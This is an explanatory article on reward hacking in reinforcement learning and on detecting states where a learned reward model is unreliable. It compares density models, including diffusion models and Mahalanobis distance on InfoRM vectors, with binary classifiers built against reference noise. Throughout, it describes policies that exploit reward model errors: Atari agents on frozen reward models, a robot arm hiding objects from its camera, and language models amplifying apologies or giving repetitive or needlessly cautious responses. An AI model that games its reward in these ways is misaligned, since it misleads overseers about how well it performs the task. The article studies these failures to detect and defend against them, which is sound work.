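# Detecting when a learned reward function is unreliable: density models and binary classifiers

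## How a learned reward function goes wrong away from its training data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. At each step the system is in some *state*, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board or the current image from a camera, and it takes an action that leads to a new state. The rule that picks the action is the *policy*. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is. Over thousands or millions of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

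In an Atari game, the rules supply the reward. Few practical tasks come with a score, so engineers often train a second model on examples that people have judged. This *reward model*, or learned reward function, is usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a predicted reward. Its predictions tend to be good for states like the examples but can be badly wrong for others. Policy training makes the problem worse because it steers the policy towards states with high predicted rewards, even when those predictions are wrong. This is the reason for using a detector, a separate model that flags states where the predicted reward is unreliable.

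A robot arm bolted to a table might be trained to lift a block in front of it, with a camera image as the state. Annotators score a few thousand images: 0 when the gripper is nowhere near the block, 1 when it holds the block in the air, and something in between when it is close. A network learns to reproduce these scores and then scores every image the camera takes during the robot's training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot policies trained on camera-based rewards, reports that engineers increasingly use rewards of this kind instead of hand-written ones.

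### Fitting a reward model

The images with scores are the *annotated states*. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, write the fitting problem as

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{(s,r)} \ell\big(r_\phi(s),\, r\big)$$

Here $s$ is an annotated state, $r$ is its label, $r_\phi(s)$ is the prediction of a network with parameters $\phi$, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between prediction and label, such as the squared difference. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimize the total penalty.

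Annotators often compare examples instead of scoring them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, presented pairs of game clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and recorded which clip the annotator preferred. Their reward model adds up the predicted rewards within each clip, giving totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, and converts these into a probability that the annotator prefers the first clip:

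$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two stretches of play have equal total predicted reward, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Even with the largest number of comparisons, 6,800, annotators judged at most 340,000 steps of play, under 1% of the 50 million steps the agent took.

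### Why the fit says little about other states

Both formulas contain terms only for labelled examples, so two reward models that agree on every labelled state have the same loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, its random starting weights and any smoothing the engineers add. Held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training data, so testing on them doesn't show which model is more accurate elsewhere.

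Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that a reward network had learned the wrong rule even though its outputs closely matched the true reward. They trained it on a small grid world where an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block and 0 otherwise. By editing the input images, they found that the network had instead learned to output 1 if no goal block is visible and 0 if one is. The two rules agree on the training data because an agent standing on the block covers it up. When the researchers deleted the block from the image, the network still output a value close to 1. Policies trained on this reward did well, even in a variant with two goals. But the paper points out that in a world with an object that made goal blocks vanish, the same reward would send the agent straight to that object.

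### Why policy training finds the errors

A reward model's average error depends on which states it is averaged over. Reward model training averages over the distribution of annotated states, whereas policy training averages over the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states that the policy visits. The occupancy measure changes as the policy trains.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model is exact except on a few worthless states, to which it assigns 1. If those states make up one in a thousand of the training distribution, the average error is only 0.001 and the model does very well on any held-out test. But a policy that reaches those states and stays there collects a predicted reward of 1 at every step and a true reward of 0. Errors in the other direction are less noticeable, because when the model scores a good state too low, training steers the policy elsewhere.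 So even if a reward model's errors are as often too low as too high, its predictions can be consistently too high for a policy optimised against it.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure harm by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best possible policy. A sufficiently small expected error in the learned reward guarantees small regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy trained on the learned reward can have large regret. Similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for straying from its starting behaviour. The same shift occurs with language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that an optimised policy may produce outputs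 that were rare or absent in the preference data.

### Failures in practice

An early demonstration comes from the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues. In most of their experiments, a program that knew the true game score supplied labels in place of a human annotator, and it normally kept supplying them while the policy trained. In one test, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the usual procedure in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use this result as their concrete example of a policy gaming a reward model.

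Persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen reward models. While the annotator was still providing labels, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. Distance from the training data may not fully explain the exploitation. Ibarz and colleagues also blame small errors in the timing of the model's predicted rewards, which they could see in a trained agent's ordinary play.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) makes the cause easier to see by using a world small enough to inspect state by state. It has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. One agent gathered the experience for labelling as it learned, and because it spent most of its time inside, the data covered the outside room thinly. The researchers then froze the reward model and computed a near-optimal policy for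 it directly, so poor policy training can't explain the results. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did substantially better than the original agent, and almost as many did substantially worse, with true returns near zero.

A map of the learned reward shows that the network had assigned spuriously high values to states in the outside room. When one of these values exceeded any reward available inside, the new policy could be drawn to that state, which explains the bad runs. Averaging five networks removed the failures in this small world. A state is a *reward delusion* when the reward model gives it a high score that the true reward does not support. Xu and Denil use the same term, and in one of their simulations a robot arm earned high predicted reward by hiding the objects from the camera.

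The states missing from a reward model's training data can be ordinary ones. McKinney and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot and varied how much practice the first agent got between rounds of labelling. With more practice, that agent ran better, but policies later trained from scratch on the learned reward ran worse. The researchers hypothesise that a practised agent produces mostly good running, so the labels contain little information about the bad running that every new policy starts with. They did not find this effect in their small worlds.

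A recent example comes from language models, where the policy is the language model, the state is a user's request together with a response, and the reward model learns from people's choices between responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Policy training amplified this pattern until the run collapsed. The paper presents this as a single illustration, without measurements. It fits the idea of unfamiliar states less well than the two rooms do, because the reward model learned to favour apologies during its own training, so they were probably not new to it. Perhaps apologies accompanied good answers in the training examples but stopped doing so once the policy produced them regardless of whether the answer was good. *From Approximation to Emergence*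 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this mechanism in general terms, explaining that strong optimisation can select the examples in which a useful correlation breaks.

The drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues are an even less clear case of a reward model failing on unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model named Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. But the robot had already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before this fine-tuning, so the optimiser only had to make an existing behaviour more common.

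### Density, boundary and outlier in one dimension

In a simpler example, the robot's state is a single number, the position of its gripper along a rail marked from 0 to 10, and the block sits at 5. True reward rises steadily from 2 to 5 and drops to zero by 6. Annotators have labelled only positions between 2 and 5, most of them around 3. The reward model reproduces the rise but, with no labels past 5 to correct it, continues upwards. It therefore predicts far more reward at 9 than at the block, which makes position 9 a reward delusion.

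A *probability density* is a curve that describes how densely the annotated states are spread along the rail. It is never negative, and the area under it is 1. Suppose it rises in a straight line from zero at 2 to a peak of 2/3 at 3, then falls in a straight line to zero at 5. A *density model* estimates this curve from the annotated states. The height of the estimated curve at a position is the *likelihood* of that position. It is usually given as a logarithm, which here is about −0.4 at 3 and −1.1 at 4. A likelihood can exceed 1 where the data are tightly concentrated, so it is not a probability.

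The *support* is the region where the density is above zero, here from 2 to 5. A *level set* is the region where the density exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1/3, the level set runs from 2.5 to 4, and lowering the threshold widens it towards the support. Many fitted models never return exactly zero, so a level set with a low threshold has to be used instead of the support.

A *binary classifier* learns to tell two sets of examples apart. If one set is the annotated states, the other set, called the *comparison data*, must come from elsewhere, such as points scattered evenly along the whole rail. The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a cutoff of 0.5 converts it into a verdict. On the rail, the verdict changes at two boundaries, one near 2 and one near 5.

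States are *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different distribution than the training data, for example if a later policy visited states between 7 and 10. Because the term refers to where a state came from, an out-of-distribution state can still be at 3, where no detector could identify it from its position alone.

Researchers usually grade detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a random outlier as stranger than a random familiar input. If three familiar inputs get strangeness scores of 1, 2 and 4 and two outliers get 3 and 5, the outlier scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

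The same measure works for any score meant to separate two groups, but a high overall figure can hide poor performance on some cases. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer separated successful drawer attempts from all failed ones with an AUROC of 0.850, but from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of only 0.539. Wrong-drawer attempts were about a sixth of all failures, too few to lower the overall figure much.

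### Two proposals for a detector

Xu and Denil compare two ways to decide whether to rely on a reward model's prediction for a new state, given the annotated states the model was trained on.

One way to detect an unreliable reward prediction is to fit a density model to the annotated states. If a new state's likelihood is above some threshold, we treat the state as familiar and trust the predicted reward. Otherwise, the prediction may be unreliable.

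The other method is to train a binary classifier to distinguish the annotated states from a set of comparison data. The predicted reward is accepted if the classifier groups the new state with the annotated ones.

Either method estimates where the reward can be trusted, without changing the reward model. On the rail, a perfect detector would flag position 9 but would not reveal that the true reward there is zero. Someone still has to decide what to do about flagged cases. Leike and colleagues suggested handing them to a human operator. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which deals with choosing the best of many language-model responses, lowers the predicted reward of unfamiliar ones. Xu and Denil replace the predicted reward with zero wherever their classifier's output is 0.5 or less. Under that rule, an arm that lifts the block in a way no annotator has seen gets no reward for it if the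 classifier flags the image.

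## The case for a density model of the training states

Anyone who has trained a reward model already has the data for a density model, because the annotated states are all it needs. Suppose annotators have scored 3,000 camera images for the robot arm. The engineers set 300 of them aside and fit a density model $p(s)$ to the other 2,700, ignoring the scores. They then compute the likelihood of each held-out image and pick a threshold $\tau$ that only a few of those images fall below. While the policy trains, they trust the predicted reward for a state $s$ only if

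$$\log p(s) \ge \tau$$

If three of the 300 held-out images fall below the threshold, the detector should flag about 1% of images like those the annotators scored. Held-out images are needed because a flexible model usually gives higher likelihoods to the images it was fitted to than to new ones from the same collection. A threshold taken from the fitted images would be too high, and the detector would flag too many familiar states.

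On the rail, the annotated states lie between 2 and 5. A false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a threshold density of about 0.067 (a log density of −2.7), so the detector accepts positions from 2.1 to 4.8. It correctly flags the reward delusion at 9, but it also flags position 5, where the block sits and the predicted reward happens to be right.

A density model has some practical advantages over a classifier. Engineers don't have to guess what unfamiliar states will look like to assemble comparison data. The model is also finished before policy training starts, so they can inspect it, and its output for a given image stays the same as the policy changes. Because the likelihood is a graded score, they can move the threshold later without retraining anything, or reduce the reward gradually as the likelihood falls.

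Likelihood should also track accuracy, because errors add more to a reward model's training loss where annotated states are plentiful than where they are scarce. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) demonstrated this effect in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, a study of networks that predict how physical systems behave. They fitted small networks to noisy samples of four functions of a single variable, with ten times as many samples at positive inputs as at negative ones. Errors were 3 to 10 times smaller at positive inputs, and the gap nearly closed once they added enough samples at negative inputs.

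### How generative models compute a likelihood

An *autoregressive model* treats an image as a sequence of pixels and predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a likelihood for the whole image:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

For a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, the sum has 7,056 terms. If the model gives the actual value of every pixel a probability of 0.25, the total is about −9,800. This is the logarithm of a probability, not a density, because pixels take a limited number of brightness values, but a detector can use it in the same way.

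A *normalizing flow* is a learned, invertible function $f$ that turns images into points following a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The density of a Gaussian has a simple formula. To get the density of the original image, the model corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around it:

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(f(x); 0, I) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

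If $f$ doubled all lengths along the rail, the states that occupied one centimetre would occupy two, so the density before stretching would be twice the density after it. In many dimensions, the determinant gives the corresponding factor.

*Diffusion models* learn to remove noise. A training algorithm adds random noise of varying strength to each example, and a network learns to recover the original. The network's output gives the *score function*, $s(z;t) = \nabla_z \log p_t(z)$, which points in the direction where the density of the noisy data rises most steeply. Here $t$ runs from 0 for clean data to $T$ for almost pure noise. The score function also defines a smooth path from an example $z(0)$ to a point $z(T)$ in the noise:

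$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\, s(z(t);t)$$

The factor $\sigma_t$ sets how quickly the noise grows at time $t$. The density of the pure noise is known, so the likelihood of the example follows from the changes in density along the path:

$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_T(z(T)) - \int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\, (\nabla \cdot s)(z(t);t)\, dt$$

The divergence $\nabla \cdot s$ measures whether neighbouring paths spread apart or come together. Near a cluster of data, the score function points inwards, so its divergence is negative. The paths run outwards and spread, so the density falls along them, and the integral adds the lost density back.

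Computing the divergence exactly would take a separate derivative for every pixel, so implementations estimate it with random vectors. Raonić and colleagues used 32 vectors, which took about 0.2 seconds per example on one graphics card. Using two vectors took 0.02 seconds and detected errors just as well. At that faster speed, scoring the 50 million steps of an Atari agent from Ibarz and colleagues one at a time would still take more than 11 days, so engineers would have to score states in batches or check only some of them.

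### Scoring the state together with the prediction

The density of the input contains no information about the prediction. Raonić and colleagues therefore fit their diffusion model to pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For a new input $x$, they run the prediction network to get $y_{\text{pred}}$ and then compute the likelihood of the pair. This joint likelihood splits into two terms:

$$\log p(x, y_{\text{pred}}) = \log p(x) + \log p(y_{\text{pred}} \mid x)$$

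The first term measures how familiar the input is. The second term is high when inputs like $x$ in the training data have outputs close to the predicted one.

A function that oscillates slowly for negative inputs and very rapidly for positive ones illustrates the second term. The 5,000 training inputs were spread evenly, so $p(x)$ is the same on both sides. A small network fitted the slow half well but predicted only the average on the fast half. The diffusion model concentrated its density around the slow curve and spread it almost evenly over the region that the fast curve fills. A prediction on the fast side therefore gets a lower joint likelihood, although its input is just as likely.

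The paper also offers a mathematical argument. Let $\ell$ be the loss on a single example and $\varepsilon$ its average over the training distribution. The loss can exceed $\varepsilon^\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, in at most a fraction $\varepsilon^{1-\alpha}$ of draws from that distribution. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, at most 10% of draws have a loss above 0.1. Assuming that the density never exceeds 1 and that its logarithm changes smoothly with the output, Raonić and colleagues derive

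$$\log \ell \le \alpha \log \varepsilon - \log p(x, y_{\text{pred}}) + O(\varepsilon^\beta)$$

where $\beta$ is another positive constant. On this bound, a high joint likelihood implies a small error, while a low one leaves the error unconstrained.

The paper calls the relation heuristic, and it is weak support for a detector. It holds with high probability for draws from the training distribution, but a detector is needed for inputs from elsewhere. The likelihood also doesn't strengthen the bound. If the density never exceeds 1, then $-\log p$ is never negative, so the bound is looser than the inequality $\ell \le \varepsilon^\alpha$ it was derived from. Many of the likelihoods in the paper's experiments are far above 1, which violates the assumption.

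The case for the joint likelihood rests on the experiments. In most of them, an example was flagged if its log-likelihood was more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median of 32 samples from the training distribution. This would flag about 7% of familiar examples if log-likelihoods were normally distributed. The threshold was too strict with four samples and became more stable as the number grew to 128. An error counted as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on the samples used to set the threshold.

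The tasks were as follows:

- **Waves:** the network predicts a wave's later shape from its initial one. It trained on 1,000 examples, and the test examples came from a wider range of shapes.
- **Fluid flow:** the network predicts how a flow develops. One version trained on a single type of flow and another on a mixture of three, and both faced six types at test time.
- **Humidity:** the network forecasts humidity 12 hours ahead. It trained on South America and was tested there and on Australia and Oceania, Africa and Asia.
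- **Brain scans:** the network outlines tumours. It trained on one kind of tumour and scan, and the test included another kind of tumour, another scan type and side views.

The table gives each result as a share of all test examples. AUROC here measures how well the joint likelihood ranks predictions with large errors as more suspicious than those with small errors.

| Task | AUROC | Correct verdict | Accepted, large error | Flagged, small error |
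|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.936 | 85.5% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Fluid flow, one type | 0.999 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Fluid flow, three types | 0.992 | 94.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Humidity | 0.992 | 95.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Brain scans | 0.808 | 74.3% | 7.7% | 18.0% |

Scatter plots for waves, fluid flow and humidity show errors falling as the joint likelihood rises. In the three-type fluid task, examples with log-likelihoods of 5.51, 5.26 and 4.99 had errors of 0.020, 0.078 and 0.451, respectively. Every humidity example from Africa and Asia fell below the threshold. In the wave task, the joint likelihood also did much better than two methods that randomly switch off parts of the prediction network and measure how much its output varies. Its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.816 and 0.642 for their best settings.

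One result counts against the original proposal, which uses the density of the state alone. When Raonić and colleagues repeated the three-type fluid task with $p(x)$ in place of the joint likelihood, the share of correct verdicts fell from 94.7% to 40.4%. Flows built from sine waves received the highest input likelihoods, but the network's errors on them were large. These flows were one of the three training types, so their high likelihood was justified. However, the network would have needed many more examples to predict them well.

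The 94.7% figure relies on a threshold set using only the other two training types, and the paper notes that errors on the sine flows remained very large. An engineer who didn't know about those errors would probably have included the sine flows when setting the threshold, and the detector might then have accepted more of them. Still, including the prediction improved every score the researchers computed. Four other scores based on diffusion models were correct about 49% of the time on this task when the model covered inputs alone, and about 79% of the time when it covered pairs of inputs and predictions.

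### One number beside thousands of pixels

Raonić and colleagues did not test reward models. In their physics tasks, the prediction is a field of values about as large as the input, so both terms of the joint likelihood can affect the total. A reward is a single number paired with an image of thousands of pixels, so the reward term may have little effect on the total.

In the autoregressive example, if the typical probability that the model gives each pixel's actual value rises from 0.25 to 0.26, the log-likelihood of an 84 by 84 image rises by about 277. If the predicted reward goes from very plausible for that image to very implausible, so that its density drops from 10 to 0.001, the joint log-likelihood falls by only about 9. A slightly plainer background could easily offset the drop from an absurd reward, so the joint likelihood would behave almost exactly like $p(s)$.

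The paper's closest test to this is image classification, where the prediction is a single label. The researchers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the label more weight by copying it into every pixel of an extra image channel. But the likelihood of a class showed no clear relation to the classifier's accuracy on it, and the most accurate class had the lowest likelihood. Photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, generally had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images, a common failure of image likelihoods.

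To fix this, they filled each pixel of the extra channel with a label drawn at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities. The channel is nearly uniform when the classifier is confident and noisy when it is unsure, and the noise lowers the likelihood. Accuracy then rose roughly in line with likelihood across the classes. House numbers no longer scored higher than CIFAR-10 images, but the two groups still overlapped. They separated more clearly only when the researchers kept just the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled with high confidence.

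This remedy is hard to transfer to rewards. It uses the classifier's uncertainty, but an ordinary reward model outputs a single number without probabilities. An ensemble like the five networks of McKinney and colleagues could supply a spread of predictions, but then the ensemble would do some of the detecting. Reward models trained on comparisons also have no correct reward values to pair with the states. An engineer could pair each state with the reward model's own prediction, but the second term would then measure only whether a prediction is typical of that model, even where the model is wrong.

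Where reward labels exist, a simple alternative is to compute the two terms separately and set a threshold for each, which would keep the pixels from outweighing the reward. But $p(r \mid s)$ is learned from the same annotated states as the reward model, so it may be just as unreliable far from them.

### Density models on small or compressed inputs

These difficulties shrink when the state is a short list of numbers. Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, used a simple density model for a simulated robot arm that had to open a microwave door. They learned a *value function*, which predicts how much reward will follow from a state rather than how good the state itself is. At each step, they added the change in value to the task's own reward, so that the robot got credit for progress. States with wrongly high values could then attract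 the policy, as reward delusions do.

Researchers fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to the positions of the robot's hand in the recorded data and set the learned value to zero wherever the mixture gave a probability below 1%. With this step, the robot solved the task consistently across five training runs, while every method they tried without it solved the task poorly.

The improvement doesn't show that a density model was necessary. Chang and colleagues got a similar result by changing the value function to $1 - \lVert \phi(s) \rVert$, where $\phi(s)$ is a vector that a network computes from the state. The value is high only when this vector is close to zero, which is unlikely to happen by accident in an unfamiliar state. The mixture also covered only the hand's position, so it could not have flagged an unfamiliar arrangement of the kitchen.

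*Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (Kumar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to detect when a robot hand is losing its grip on a screwdriver or a valve. The model is trained on recordings of normal task execution, with states consisting of the hand's joint configuration and the object's orientation. To check a state, the system generates several continuations from it, adds noise to each and measures how well the model can remove the noise. This measure substitutes for the likelihood, and when its average over the continuations drops below a threshold, the robot stops turning the object and repositions its fingers.

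This study compares the diffusion model with Recovery RL, a detector that needs examples of failure. Recovery RL learns to predict the probability that an action will lead to a violation, such as dropping the screwdriver. It was trained on 130 simulated attempts with random pushes. On the physical robot, the diffusion model detected that recovery was necessary, but Recovery RL did not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing noisy data during training may have helped the diffusion model cope with the change from simulation to hardware.

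The full system with the diffusion model turned the screwdriver by an average of 1.08 radians, compared with 0.55 for Recovery RL. But each system made only ten attempts, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the two systems also plan their recoveries differently. The likelihood was much less useful as a target for planning. In simulation, when the robot chose its recovery movements by trying to raise the likelihood directly, it dropped the screwdriver in 96% of recoveries, compared with 17% for the full system.

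For language models, the input is a long text, so it has to be compressed first. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each request and response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from that vector alone. InfoRM is trained so that the vector predicts which response people prefer, with a penalty on any other information the vector carries about the text.

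They then fit a single Gaussian to the vectors of responses that the language model gave before reinforcement learning. If $\mu$ is the mean of these vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* of a new vector $v$ is

$$D^2 = (v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how far $v$ lies from the mean of the familiar vectors, counting a deviation as larger in directions where those vectors vary little. The log density of the Gaussian is $-\tfrac{1}{2}D^2$ plus a constant, so a threshold on $D$ is also a threshold on the density.

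The Gaussian assumption also gives a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. If the familiar vectors are Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has entries. For vectors with 128 entries, $D^2$ averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of familiar responses. Miao and colleagues flag responses above this 1% threshold and track the share flagged during policy training.

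They tested this with four language models and 15 datasets. To label exploitation, they asked GPT-4 to identify responses that were badly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. In plots of the distances, these responses formed a distinct group far from the others. With a standard reward model, the flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. On the two datasets where they tried stopping training in response to that rise, the result was better than continuing with the same reward model or using the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.

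The compression seems essential, because outliers among a standard reward model's internal vectors did not reliably correspond to exploitation. The choice of distance also mattered, because the groups overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance between InfoRM's vectors.

Unlike the original proposal, InfoRM's test uses the language model's earlier responses as its reference set instead of the annotated ones, so strictly it detects drift from the starting policy. Miao and colleagues assume in one proof that the two sets have the same distribution, but in their main experiments the annotated comparisons came from existing public datasets, not from the models they were training. A response could therefore be typical of the starting model and still be unlike anything the annotators judged.

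Compression can also discard the evidence that a state is unfamiliar. The grid-world network of Michaud and colleagues gave a high reward whenever no goal block was visible. It may well have mapped an image with the block deleted to nearly the same vector as an image of the agent standing on the block. If so, a density model fitted to those vectors would not flag the false reward.

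## The case for a classifier that learns only the boundary

A detector only has to decide whether each new state is familiar. A density model also estimates how much more common one familiar state is than another, which does not affect the decision if both are well above the threshold. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised people with limited data to solve the problem they have directly, without solving a more general one as an intermediate step. His principle favours a binary classifier that learns only the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states.

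Estimating a density amounts to estimating every level set and then picking one. For this reason, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe density estimation as generally the route to a level set that needs the most samples. An identity in Mason and Polonik (2009), *Asymptotic Normality of Plug-in Level Set Estimates*, makes the relation exact. Let $C(c)$ be the level set of the true density $f$ at threshold $c$, and $\hat{C}(c)$ the level set of an estimate $\hat{f}$. Then

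$$\int_0^\infty \lambda\big(\hat{C}(c) \,\triangle\, C(c)\big)\, dc = \int \big|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\big|\, dx$$

Here $\triangle$ denotes the region in exactly one of the two sets, and $\lambda$ measures its length, area or volume. The total error of the density is therefore the sum of the level-set errors at all thresholds, while a detector uses only one threshold.

A density model can be badly wrong about the density and still get nearly all the verdicts right. On the rail, the density of annotated states peaks at 3. Suppose a model estimates the mirror image of that curve, with the peak at 4. The total absolute error is 0.5 out of a possible 2. At a threshold of 0.5, the true level set runs from 2.75 to 3.5 and the estimated one from 3.5 to 4.25, so they don't overlap. But at 0.067, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model accepts positions from 2.2 to 4.9 instead of 2.1 to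 4.8.

### Turning a level set into a classification problem

A common way to get comparison data for a classifier is to generate artificial outliers. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* how to generate them so that the classifier learns a level set.

Let $Q$ be the distribution of annotated states and $\mu$ a known *reference distribution* that supplies the comparison data. Let $h(x)$ be the density of $Q$ relative to $\mu$. If both distributions have ordinary densities, $h(x)$ is the ratio of $Q$'s density at $x$ to $\mu$'s. The aim is to find the states where $h$ exceeds a chosen level $\rho$.

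Imagine a stream of training examples. Each one comes from the annotated states with probability $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ and from the reference distribution otherwise. Around a point $x$, annotated examples arrive in proportion to $s\,h(x)$ and comparison examples in proportion to $1-s$. The ideal classifier outputs the share of examples at $x$ that are annotated:

$$D(x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s} = \frac{h(x)}{h(x) + \rho}$$

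Dividing the numerator and denominator by $s$ gives the second form, because $(1-s)/s = \rho$. The output exceeds 0.5 exactly where $h$ exceeds $\rho$, so a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 accepts the desired level set.

For example, suppose the annotated states follow a standard normal distribution, $N(0,1)$, and the reference distribution is uniform between −5 and 5. The uniform density is 0.1, so $h$ is ten times the normal density. With $\rho = 0.54$, the annotated states get a weight of about 0.65 and the noise 0.35.

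| Position $x$ | Normal density | $h(x)$ | Classifier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 3.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 2.42 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Within the range of the noise, the classifier accepts every position less than 2 from the centre. It flags about 4.6% of annotated states and accepts 40% of the noise. Its overall error rate is 17%, and no classifier can do better, because some of the noise lands among the annotated states. A much lower error rate would suggest that the two sets hardly overlap, which causes other problems.

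A higher $\rho$ gives the noise more weight and shrinks the accepted region. To accept everything within a distance of 3 from the centre, $\rho$ would have to fall to 0.044, which raises the weight of the annotated states to 0.96. Engineers can apply these weights in the training loss, however many examples of each kind they collect.

The reference distribution has to cover every state that might occur. There is no noise at position 6, and the normal density there is tiny but not zero, so the ideal classifier would accept 6 even though it rejects 3. Covering the whole range is easy on a rail marked from 0 to 10.

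Steinwart and colleagues stress that $\mu$ and $\rho$ together define what counts as an outlier. An ordinary density is relative to a uniform reference, so most density methods involve the same choice, although users rarely notice it.

### Scoring a detector without real outliers

Engineers can grade a detector by its classification error rate on held-out annotated states and fresh reference points. Steinwart and colleagues proved that this error rate approaches its minimum exactly when the region where the detector disagrees with the true level set shrinks to nothing. Engineers can't measure that region directly, because the true level set is unknown, but they can use the error rate to tune a detector, or to compare a classifier with a thresholded density model, before they have seen any real outliers.

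The researchers used this measure to compare four methods. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a boundary with a wide margin between two sets of examples. They trained it to separate the data from uniform noise. The others were a single Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary without comparison data.

The single Gaussian did best on artificial data with ten nearly Gaussian features, and the mixture did best on a version with two clusters. This is expected, since each model had the right form for its data. The classifier came second at most thresholds in both tests. The third test used 11,664 hourly records of one computer's outgoing network traffic, each with 12 features. The classifier and the mixture had nearly identical error rates at all but one threshold, and both did much better than the other two methods at nearly every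 threshold. The researchers also tried a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps up, but it did substantially worse than the other methods in every test.

These results support using the classifier when no one knows the right form for the density. They don't show that it beats a well-chosen density model. All three tests also used 12 features or fewer and measured performance against uniform noise, so they don't show how the methods would compare on camera images.

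### Recovering the density from a classifier

Rearranging the formula for the ideal classifier gives

$$h(x) = \rho\, \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)}$$

The fraction on the right is the *odds* that the example is an annotated state. At position 0 in the table, the odds are about 7.4. Multiplying them by 0.54 gives a density ratio of 4.0, and multiplying that ratio by the noise density of 0.1 gives the height of the normal curve, 0.40. A classifier whose probabilities are accurate everywhere has therefore learned the whole density, including all its level sets, so it hasn't avoided the harder problem.

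Whether a classifier learns this much depends on its training loss. Neural networks usually train with a logarithmic loss, which is lowest when the probabilities are right at every point. SVMs use the *hinge loss*, for which the ideal output is +1 on one side of the boundary and −1 on the other. This is closer to Vapnik's advice, but the ideal output doesn't rank accepted states against each other. Engineers also have to change the weights and retrain to move the threshold, which they don't have to do with a density model.

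Some methods use the odds formula on purpose. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) describes one by Hempstalk, Frank and Witten, who generated outliers from a known distribution, trained decision trees to distinguish them from the data, and converted the trees' probabilities into densities. In practice, they chose the outlier distribution by first fitting a density to the data, so the method still needs the kind of model that the classifier was supposed to replace.

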